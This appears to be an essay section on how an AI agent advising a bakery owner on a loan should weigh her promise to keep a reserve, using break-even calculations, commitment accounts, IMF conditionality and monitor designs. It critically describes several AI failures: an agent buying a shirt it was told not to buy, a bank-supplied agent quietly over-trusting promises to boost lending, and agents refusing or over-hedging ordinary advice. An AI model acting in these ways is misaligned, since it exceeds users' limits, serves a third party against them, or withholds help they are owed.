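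In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin argued that online companies that collect people's data owe them duties of care and loyalty, much as doctors and lawyers do. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that these companies' directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests can conflict with those of users. They argued that if a company makes its money from such a conflict, a vague duty of loyalty will do little to change its behaviour and may distract from stronger regulation.

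Duties of care also have a drawback. A company that fears lawsuits can tell its agent to refuse questions about loans or to fill each answer with disclaimers. An owner who can't afford an accountant would then get no advice on whether her promise is realistic. This is a good argument against very strict liability for a general chatbot, but it is much weaker when the company sells financial advice.

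Khan and Pozen's objection matters most if the bank supplies the agent. The bank earns interest on the loan and has a claim on the owner's house, so it can profit from a loan that turns out badly for her. An agent that accepts every promise would help the bank lend more, and no single answer would look disloyal. A duty of loyalty would give the owner grounds to complain, but she would struggle to prove that the agent had been too trusting on purpose. A regulator could find out more easily by giving the agent the same bakery case with and without the promise and comparing its advice.

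## Choosing and wording the recommendation

Professional rules limit what an adviser may assume, but an agent still has to tell the bakery owner whether to take a loan and, if so, which one. The earlier examples assumed a single gain for her from keeping the reserve and a single loss from spending it, and they compared expanding only with not expanding. In practice, the reserve matters mostly if business slows, and she could also expand on a smaller scale.

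### A second shop or a bigger first one

Suppose the owner can borrow $400,000 to open the second shop (the full expansion) or $100,000 to enlarge her current shop. There is a 25 percent chance of a downturn during the loan term. The table shows her results in thousands of dollars, compared with not expanding.

| | No downturn | Downturn, reserve there | Downturn, reserve gone |
|---|---|---|---|
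| Full expansion | 160 | −20 | −500 |
| Smaller expansion | 70 | 0 | −40 |

The loss of $500,000 is so large because, without the reserve, she could not pay the bank and might lose both shops and her house.

Let *q* be the compliance probability in a downturn, meaning the chance that the $60,000 is still there when trade falls. The average results are:

- **Full expansion:** 0.75 × 160 + 0.25 × [*q* × (−20) + (1 − *q*) × (−500)] = −5 + 120*q*
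- **Smaller expansion:** 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × [*q* × 0 + (1 − *q*) × (−40)] = 42.5 + 10*q*

These are equal when 110*q* = 47.5, so the break-even probability is about 43 percent. Above that, the second shop is better on average.

The break-even probability depends on the alternatives as well as on the promise. If the only alternative is not expanding, the full expansion is the better choice once *q* passes 4 percent, so an agent that left out the smaller loan would recommend the second shop to nearly everyone.

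Now suppose the agent estimates that the owner, allowing for her promise, would comply 97 percent of the time in good years and 40 percent in a downturn, when she would need the cash more and count on the future less. Her overall rate is 0.75 × 97 + 0.25 × 40, or about 83 percent. At that rate, the full expansion averages $94,000 and the smaller one $51,000, so the second shop looks like an easy choice.

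But the reserve doesn't affect her results in good years, so only the 40 percent counts. At 40 percent, the full expansion averages $43,000 and the smaller one averages $46,500, so the smaller one is better.

An agent is less likely to make this mistake if it asks the owner what she would do in a bad year, which is when the reserve matters. For example, it could ask, "If takings fell by a third next winter, what would you spend the $60,000 on?" If it only asks, "Will you keep the reserve?", she may picture an ordinary year.

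### Finding out and locking up

Before she chooses, the owner could look for more evidence about herself. The *value of information* is how much knowing something would improve the average result of her decision. If she could learn for certain whether the reserve would be there in a downturn, she would open the second shop in the 40 percent of cases where it would, and average $115,000. In the other 60 percent, she would enlarge the first shop and average $42,500. Her overall average would be $71,500, compared with the $46,500 she can expect now, so evidence about the reserve can be worth at most $25,000 to her.

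Real evidence is worth less because it can mislead. Suppose, as in the test proposed for language models, that 20 percent of owners who would keep the reserve have a record of spending their savings, against 60 percent of those who wouldn't. If her bank statements show no such spending, *q* rises to 57 percent and she should open the second shop. If they do, it falls to 18 percent and she should take the smaller loan. Deciding this way averages $55,100, so half an hour spent checking the statements is worth about $8,600 to her.

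She can do better still by raising *q* instead of estimating it. Suppose she moves the $60,000 to an account that requires her accountant's signature for withdrawals. Over three years she gives up about $5,400 in interest and pays the accountant $4,600, for a total cost of $10,000. If the account raises *q* to 95 percent, the full expansion averages −$5,000 + $114,000 − $10,000, or $99,000.

This is also more than the $71,500 she would average with perfect foresight. If she foresaw that she would spend the reserve, she could avoid the loss only by giving up the second shop, whereas the account lets her open it with much less risk. The account would pay for itself even if it worked less well than this, as long as it raised *q* from 40 percent to a little over 51 percent.

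The accountant has to agree beforehand to release the money for loan instalments and wages when takings fall short, or the reserve would be useless.

### Shaky estimates and the fear of ruin

An agent that puts *q* at 40 percent might mean anything from 20 to 60. If the owner cares only about her average result, this uncertainty doesn't change which loan is better today. Each loan's average result rises in a straight line with *q*, so an even chance of 20 or 60 percent gives the same average as 40 percent. But the range includes the break-even value, so more evidence could still change the advice.

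An agent should estimate the chance of a downturn just as carefully. If it is 15 percent instead of 25, the full expansion is better on average even if the reserve is certain to be gone. If it is 40 percent, the break-even value of *q* rises to 74 percent. An agent could easily spend a long conversation on the owner's willpower and still use a 25 percent figure with no evidence behind it.

Averages also count a $500,000 loss as only 500 times as bad as a $1,000 loss, and most people would disagree if the larger sum included their house. Economists often allow for this by treating equal proportional changes in wealth as equally important, so that halving what someone owns hurts as much as doubling it would help. With only her promise to rely on, the full expansion carries a 15 percent chance of the $500,000 loss (0.25 × 0.6).

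If everything the owner has is worth $600,000, this rule raises the break-even for *q* from 43 percent to about 80 percent. She would consider the full expansion, backed only by her promise, no better than a certain loss of $54,000, and the smaller expansion as good as a certain gain of $45,000.

Another owner might be willing to take more risk, or have family who could take her in. The agent can't tell from an owner's accounts how she feels about ruin, so it should ask her what she could lose and still start again.

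### Finding the assumptions that matter

The plan depends on more than the owner's promise. In 1993, James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described a method for finding a plan's other assumptions. They had developed it for the US Army and called it *assumption-based planning*. Planners list everything the plan takes for granted, then pick out the assumptions that are both *load-bearing* (the plan would have to change if they failed) and *vulnerable* (something plausible could make them fail in the plan's lifetime).

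For each of these assumptions, they choose a *signpost* (an early warning), a *shaping action* that helps keep the assumption true, and a *hedging action* that prepares for its failure.

Once an agent has the payoffs, it can test how much its recommendation depends on each assumption. The full expansion with the co-signed account has an average payoff of $99,000. The table shows how far each assumption can worsen, with the others unchanged, before the smaller loan becomes better on average.

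| Assumption | Expected | The smaller loan is better if |
|---|---|---|
| The account preserves the reserve in a downturn | 95% | Below about 51% |
| The bank waits while the reserve pays the instalments | Certain | Below about 54% |
| A downturn comes during the loan | 25% | Above about 73% |
| Gain from the second shop in good times | $160,000 | Below $90,000 |
| The landlord has the premises ready in March | No delay | More than ten months late, at $5,000 a month |

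Even if the landlord badly broke the promise, the choice would be the same, so the agent needn't spend long on it. The risk in the second row is more surprising. A downturn would probably put the bakery in breach of its coverage covenant. Nobody has asked the bank whether it would then call in the loan, but if it did, the owner could lose $500,000 even with her reserve untouched.

As a shaping action, she can try to get a lower required ratio, or a written promise from the bank not to call in the loan while she pays on time. A break clause in the lease would be a hedge. The signpost is the coverage ratio, which she can calculate every month instead of waiting for the quarterly test.

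### Preconditions

An agent can often replace a promise about an assumption with something firmer. The simplest replacement is a precondition, which turns "I will open the account" into "the account is open".

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has long experience of both. It lends to governments that are struggling to pay their foreign bills, and pays out the money in instalments. *How to Gain the Most from Structural Conditionality of IMF-Supported Programs* (Andritzky, Munkacsi and Wang, 2021) describes the IMF's two main ways of asking for reforms. A *prior action* is a step the government must take before the IMF's board approves the loan or completes a review. A *structural benchmark* is a step the government promises to take by a later date.

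Governments carry out prior actions far more reliably than promises, though mostly because they don't get the money until they do. In *Structural Conditionality*, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that governments met 54 percent of later conditions on time, and fewer than a third of those that would have brought lasting change. The count left out prior actions, because governments meet them "almost by definition", and programmes that had collapsed. With those programmes included, the rate was below half.

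*Structural Conditions, Structural Reforms and Growth in IMF-Supported Programs* (Kim and Lee, 2021) gives newer and higher figures. In 131 loan programmes from 2008 to 2019, governments met between 69 and 77 percent of conditions on time, depending on the type of loan. That count includes prior actions and excludes the 28 percent of conditions whose outcome is unknown because the programme ended early or a review never took place. If governments had met none of those on time, the rate would be only 50 to 55 percent. The missing cases are largely the ones in trouble, so an agent that quoted the higher figure would repeat the mistake with the bakery's 83 percent.

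A harder test of a precondition is whether someone who meets it then keeps her other promises. IMF staff who reviewed the evidence in 2005 were doubtful. They found that programmes with more prior actions (the IMF's term for preconditions) were neither more nor less likely to stop early, and that adding prior actions did not bring later compliance up to the average. They suspected that some governments carried out the steps "to the letter, but not in spirit".

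But the IMF asks for more prior actions from countries with poor records, so a simple comparison makes prior actions look less effective than they are. Ramakrishnan and Thomas (2006), in *The Incidence and Effectiveness of Prior Actions in IMF supported Programs*, accounted for each country's record and found that prior actions were associated with better compliance on other conditions. Both findings can be true if prior actions improve weak performers' compliance without raising it to the average.

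According to the IMF review, five of Romania's programmes had gone off track before the one that began in 2001, which was the first the country completed. It had 48 prior actions, which made up half of its structural conditions. The government supported tougher preconditions as a way to overcome vested interests at home. An owner who knows that her family will ask for the money might welcome a precondition for the same reason.

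For the bakery, the best preconditions are those that stay in effect after she meets them. For example, an account that requires a second signature will still require it in month 20.

### Locked accounts

Evidence on such accounts comes mainly from small savers. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes a trial in which a rural bank in the Philippines offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that paid ordinary interest but allowed no withdrawals until a date or a balance the client had picked. The only exceptions were a documented medical emergency, death in the family or move out of the area. About 28 percent of the clients opened an account.

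After a year, clients who had received the offer, including those who turned it down, had increased their savings by 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group. That was about 80 percent of their starting balance. Ashraf and colleagues also sent marketers to a third group to encourage saving in ordinary accounts. Clients offered the locked account were 5.6 percentage points more likely than this group to have increased their savings, though the difference in average savings was not statistically significant.

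Results varied widely around the average. Half of the locked accounts received nothing after the opening deposit of 100 pesos. But 110 accounts reached their chosen date within the year, and clients left the money in 109 of them.

The empty accounts are less of a worry for the bakery. The Philippine account blocked withdrawals but didn't require deposits, and the owner already has her $60,000. The bigger worry is that most people offered a lock turn it down, so the agent needs advice ready for an owner who says no.

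A later trial in the Philippines gives a reason to be careful about the design. Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* describes an account whose clients agreed to make weekly deposits and chose their own penalty for falling behind. On average, people offered the account saved much more than a comparison group, but 55 percent of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. The researchers concluded that many had overestimated their self-control and chosen a penalty too small to keep them depositing.

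A $500 fee won't stop the owner from buying a van with the reserve if the purchase would be worth $5,000 to her at the time. A fee large enough to stop her would also penalize her for using the reserve to pay wages in a slump. Requiring the accountant's co-signature works better because the accountant can approve spending on wages and refuse it for a van.

Neither trial shows that a lock would raise *q* to 95 percent, but for this decision anything above about 51 percent is enough on average.

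### Staged borrowing

The owner could also borrow in stages, drawing part of the loan now and the rest later if the reserve is still intact. This limits her loss if things go wrong early, but the agent learns less from it than one might expect.

Suppose 99 percent of owners who would hold the reserve in a downturn also hold it through a good year, and 96 percent of owners who would not hold it in a downturn do too. If she still has the money after a good year, *q* rises only from 40 to 41 percent. The second stage should therefore wait for a period that puts some strain on her, such as the new shop's first winter.

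She could create the strain herself before borrowing. The loan would cost about $8,300 a month, so she could put that amount into savings each month for six months without touching the $60,000. If she can't manage this, she will find out before she owes the bank anything. If she can, she will have about $50,000 more in savings.

The IMF has a version of this called a staff-monitored programme, in which the government of a country with a poor record follows an agreed plan before it gets a loan. The IMF review counted 29 of these programmes between 2000 and September 2004. Only about a third led to a loan. The countries that got loans then scored about 1.5 on a compliance scale from 0 to 2, against an average of 1.4 for all programmes. The difference is small and rests on ten countries, but they came from a group with weak records, so matching the average is a good result.

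Stages also give the lender a way to respond to a broken promise. When a government misses a benchmark, the IMF often turns it into a prior action for the next instalment. Ghana missed a December 2024 deadline to connect its procurement system to its public finance system. The step then became a prior action, and Ghana completed it in May 2025, MyJoyOnline reported. The bakery's loan could work the same way. If the reserve is short when the owner wants the second stage, she would have to refill it first.

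### Tripwires and plans that survive a breach

A tripwire without a named response only produces worry. "Review the finances if the reserve runs low" leaves open what counts as low, who reviews them and what happens next. A better version is "If the balance is under $30,000 on the first of the month, the accountant tells the owner that day, and she rings the bank and the landlord within the week." Ringing the landlord helps only if the lease has a break clause.

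The most thorough substitute is a plan she can survive even if she breaks the promise. Suppose she pays another $10,000 for a break clause and a capped personal guarantee, which together would cut her loss in a downturn without the reserve from $500,000 to $200,000. The full expansion then averages at least $60,000 even if she is certain to spend the reserve. That is better than the smaller loan, so the choice no longer depends on her promise.

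The table compares the options in thousands of dollars, including the cost of each arrangement. The last column gives the certain gain or loss that a cautious owner with $600,000 would consider as good as the option.

| Option | Chance of the reserve in a downturn | Worst result | Average result | Worth to a cautious owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full expansion, promise only | 40% | −500 | 43 | −54 |
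| Smaller expansion | 40% | −40 | 46.5 | 45 |
| Full expansion, limited loss | 40% | −210 | 78 | 62 |
| Full expansion, co-signed account | 95% | −510 | 99 | 84 |
| Full expansion, both | 95% | −220 | 93 | 87 |

If she goes by averages alone, she should get the co-signed account and not limit the loss. A cautious owner would pay for both, because the account still leaves a small chance of ruin. The figures for the account depend on the bank waiting, so she needs to settle whether it will before relying on them.

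### When the agent can act

An agent with authority to draw the loan has to complete its checks before taking the step it can't undo. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, give the example of a refund agent that should be unable to send the money until it has established that the order exists, the customer has returned the item and the amount is right. In their design, a separate program called a monitor records what the agent has established and blocks the refund if anything is missing.

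Some failures can be spotted before the agent runs. Barke and Murali describe an agent that is instructed to issue refunds but has no tool to check whether the item came back. An agent told to "draw the loan once the reserve is in place" has the same problem if it has no access to the account. Its designers should either give it access or not let it draw the loan.

Evidence also goes out of date. A balance that the agent read in March doesn't justify drawing the loan in May, so the agent should check the account again just before it draws. Limits on single payments can fail too. Seven payments of $5,000 can also buy a $35,000 van, so the monitor has to add payments together.

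The owner's instructions need to reach whoever moves the money. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that is told to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and buys it anyway. The shop sees a valid login and completes the sale, because the instruction not to buy never left the agent's system. Luitel proposes a signed record of the user's limits that the shop checks before completing the sale, with a fresh confirmation for something as serious as a bank transfer.

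The bank or the accountant should enforce the bakery's rule of "instalments and wages only". If the rule exists only in the agent's instructions, it fails whenever the agent fails. The co-signed account therefore has to be in place before the agent draws the loan.

### A poor recommendation and a good one

Many advisers would write something like this:

> The loan looks affordable and the second shop should be profitable. I recommend signing, provided you keep your $60,000 reserve for the full 36 months. I also suggest consulting a financial professional before you decide.

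Each sentence is defensible, but the advice is poor. It doesn't say how likely the condition is to hold or how likely it needs to be. It forbids the owner to use the reserve in an emergency. It leaves out the smaller loan, and nobody will check anything. This is better:

> I recommend the $100,000 loan unless you lock up your reserve and get the bank's agreement before signing, in which case the $400,000 loan is the better choice. The second shop is worth the risk only if your $60,000 is still there when trade turns down, and I think the chance of that is about 40 percent. I believe you mean to keep it, but your statements show that the last slow winter used up most of your savings. The larger loan needs a chance of at least 43 percent to beat the smaller one on average, and nearer 80 percent if losing your house would be a disaster for you. You could lock the money up in an account that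 your accountant must co-sign, with withdrawals allowed only for loan payments and wages when takings fall short. This would cost about $10,000 over three years, and I think it would raise the chance to about 95 percent. The bank would also need to confirm in writing that it won't call in the loan while you are paying on time. I can't see the account, so I suggest asking your accountant to check it on the first of each month. If it falls below $45,000, I suggest taking out nothing beyond your salary, and if it falls below $30,000, I suggest ringing the bank and the landlord that week. These are estimates, and I'd like to know if I have misread that winter, because it could change my answer.

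This version describes the condition in the form the owner will face, money in the account during a downturn. It gives the estimate, the reason for it and the break-even, so she can see how close the decision is. It includes the smaller loan as a fallback and identifies who will check. It also separates what she said from what the agent infers.

The percentages look more exact than they are. An agent with weak evidence could write "somewhat less likely than not" instead of "about 40 percent", but it should still give the break-even as a number, because that number comes from her own figures.

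### Paternalism, unread caveats and excess caution

The owner might say that it is her money and her shop, and that she didn't ask for a guardian. She has a point. At 40 percent, the two loans differ by only $3,500 on average. Only she can decide whether having a second shop means more to her than that, and whether she accepts a 15 percent chance of losing $500,000. If both are true, the larger loan could be right for her even without a lock.

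The agent should therefore offer the co-signed account and accept a refusal, as the Philippine bank did when most of the clients it approached declined. It shouldn't hide the larger loan from her or exaggerate the danger to persuade her.

Another objection is that nobody reads caveats. This is a good reason to reorder the advice so that the opening is safe for someone who reads no further. If the owner reads only the main clause of the poor version, she signs for $400,000 with nothing but her promise behind it, whereas the opening words of the better version lead her to take the smaller loan, and the most she can lose is $40,000.

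A condition can also work through reminders outside the agent's written advice. The accountant will ask about the van whether or not the user remembers the agent's third paragraph. The user could also name the account "Slump money: wages and loan only". Ashraf and colleagues had clients write down what they were saving for, and thought this labelling might explain part of the effect of the savings account they studied.

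On these figures, the strongest objection is that the agent may be too cautious. An owner who would certainly have held the reserve loses $62,500 on average if the agent talks her into the smaller loan. An owner who would certainly have spent it loses $47,500 on average if the agent talks her into the larger one. Wrongly doubting an owner therefore costs more on average than wrongly trusting her, so the break-even probability that she will hold the reserve is below 50 percent, and only fear of ruin raises it.

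An agent that advises against every plan that depends on a promise would therefore do real harm, mostly to reliable people. An agent can limit this harm by mentioning only conditions that could change the choice, so here it should leave out the landlord's completion date. It should also prefer safeguards that cost a reliable owner little. If the owner would have held the reserve anyway, the co-signed account costs her $10,000, less than a sixth of what she would lose by giving up the second shop.
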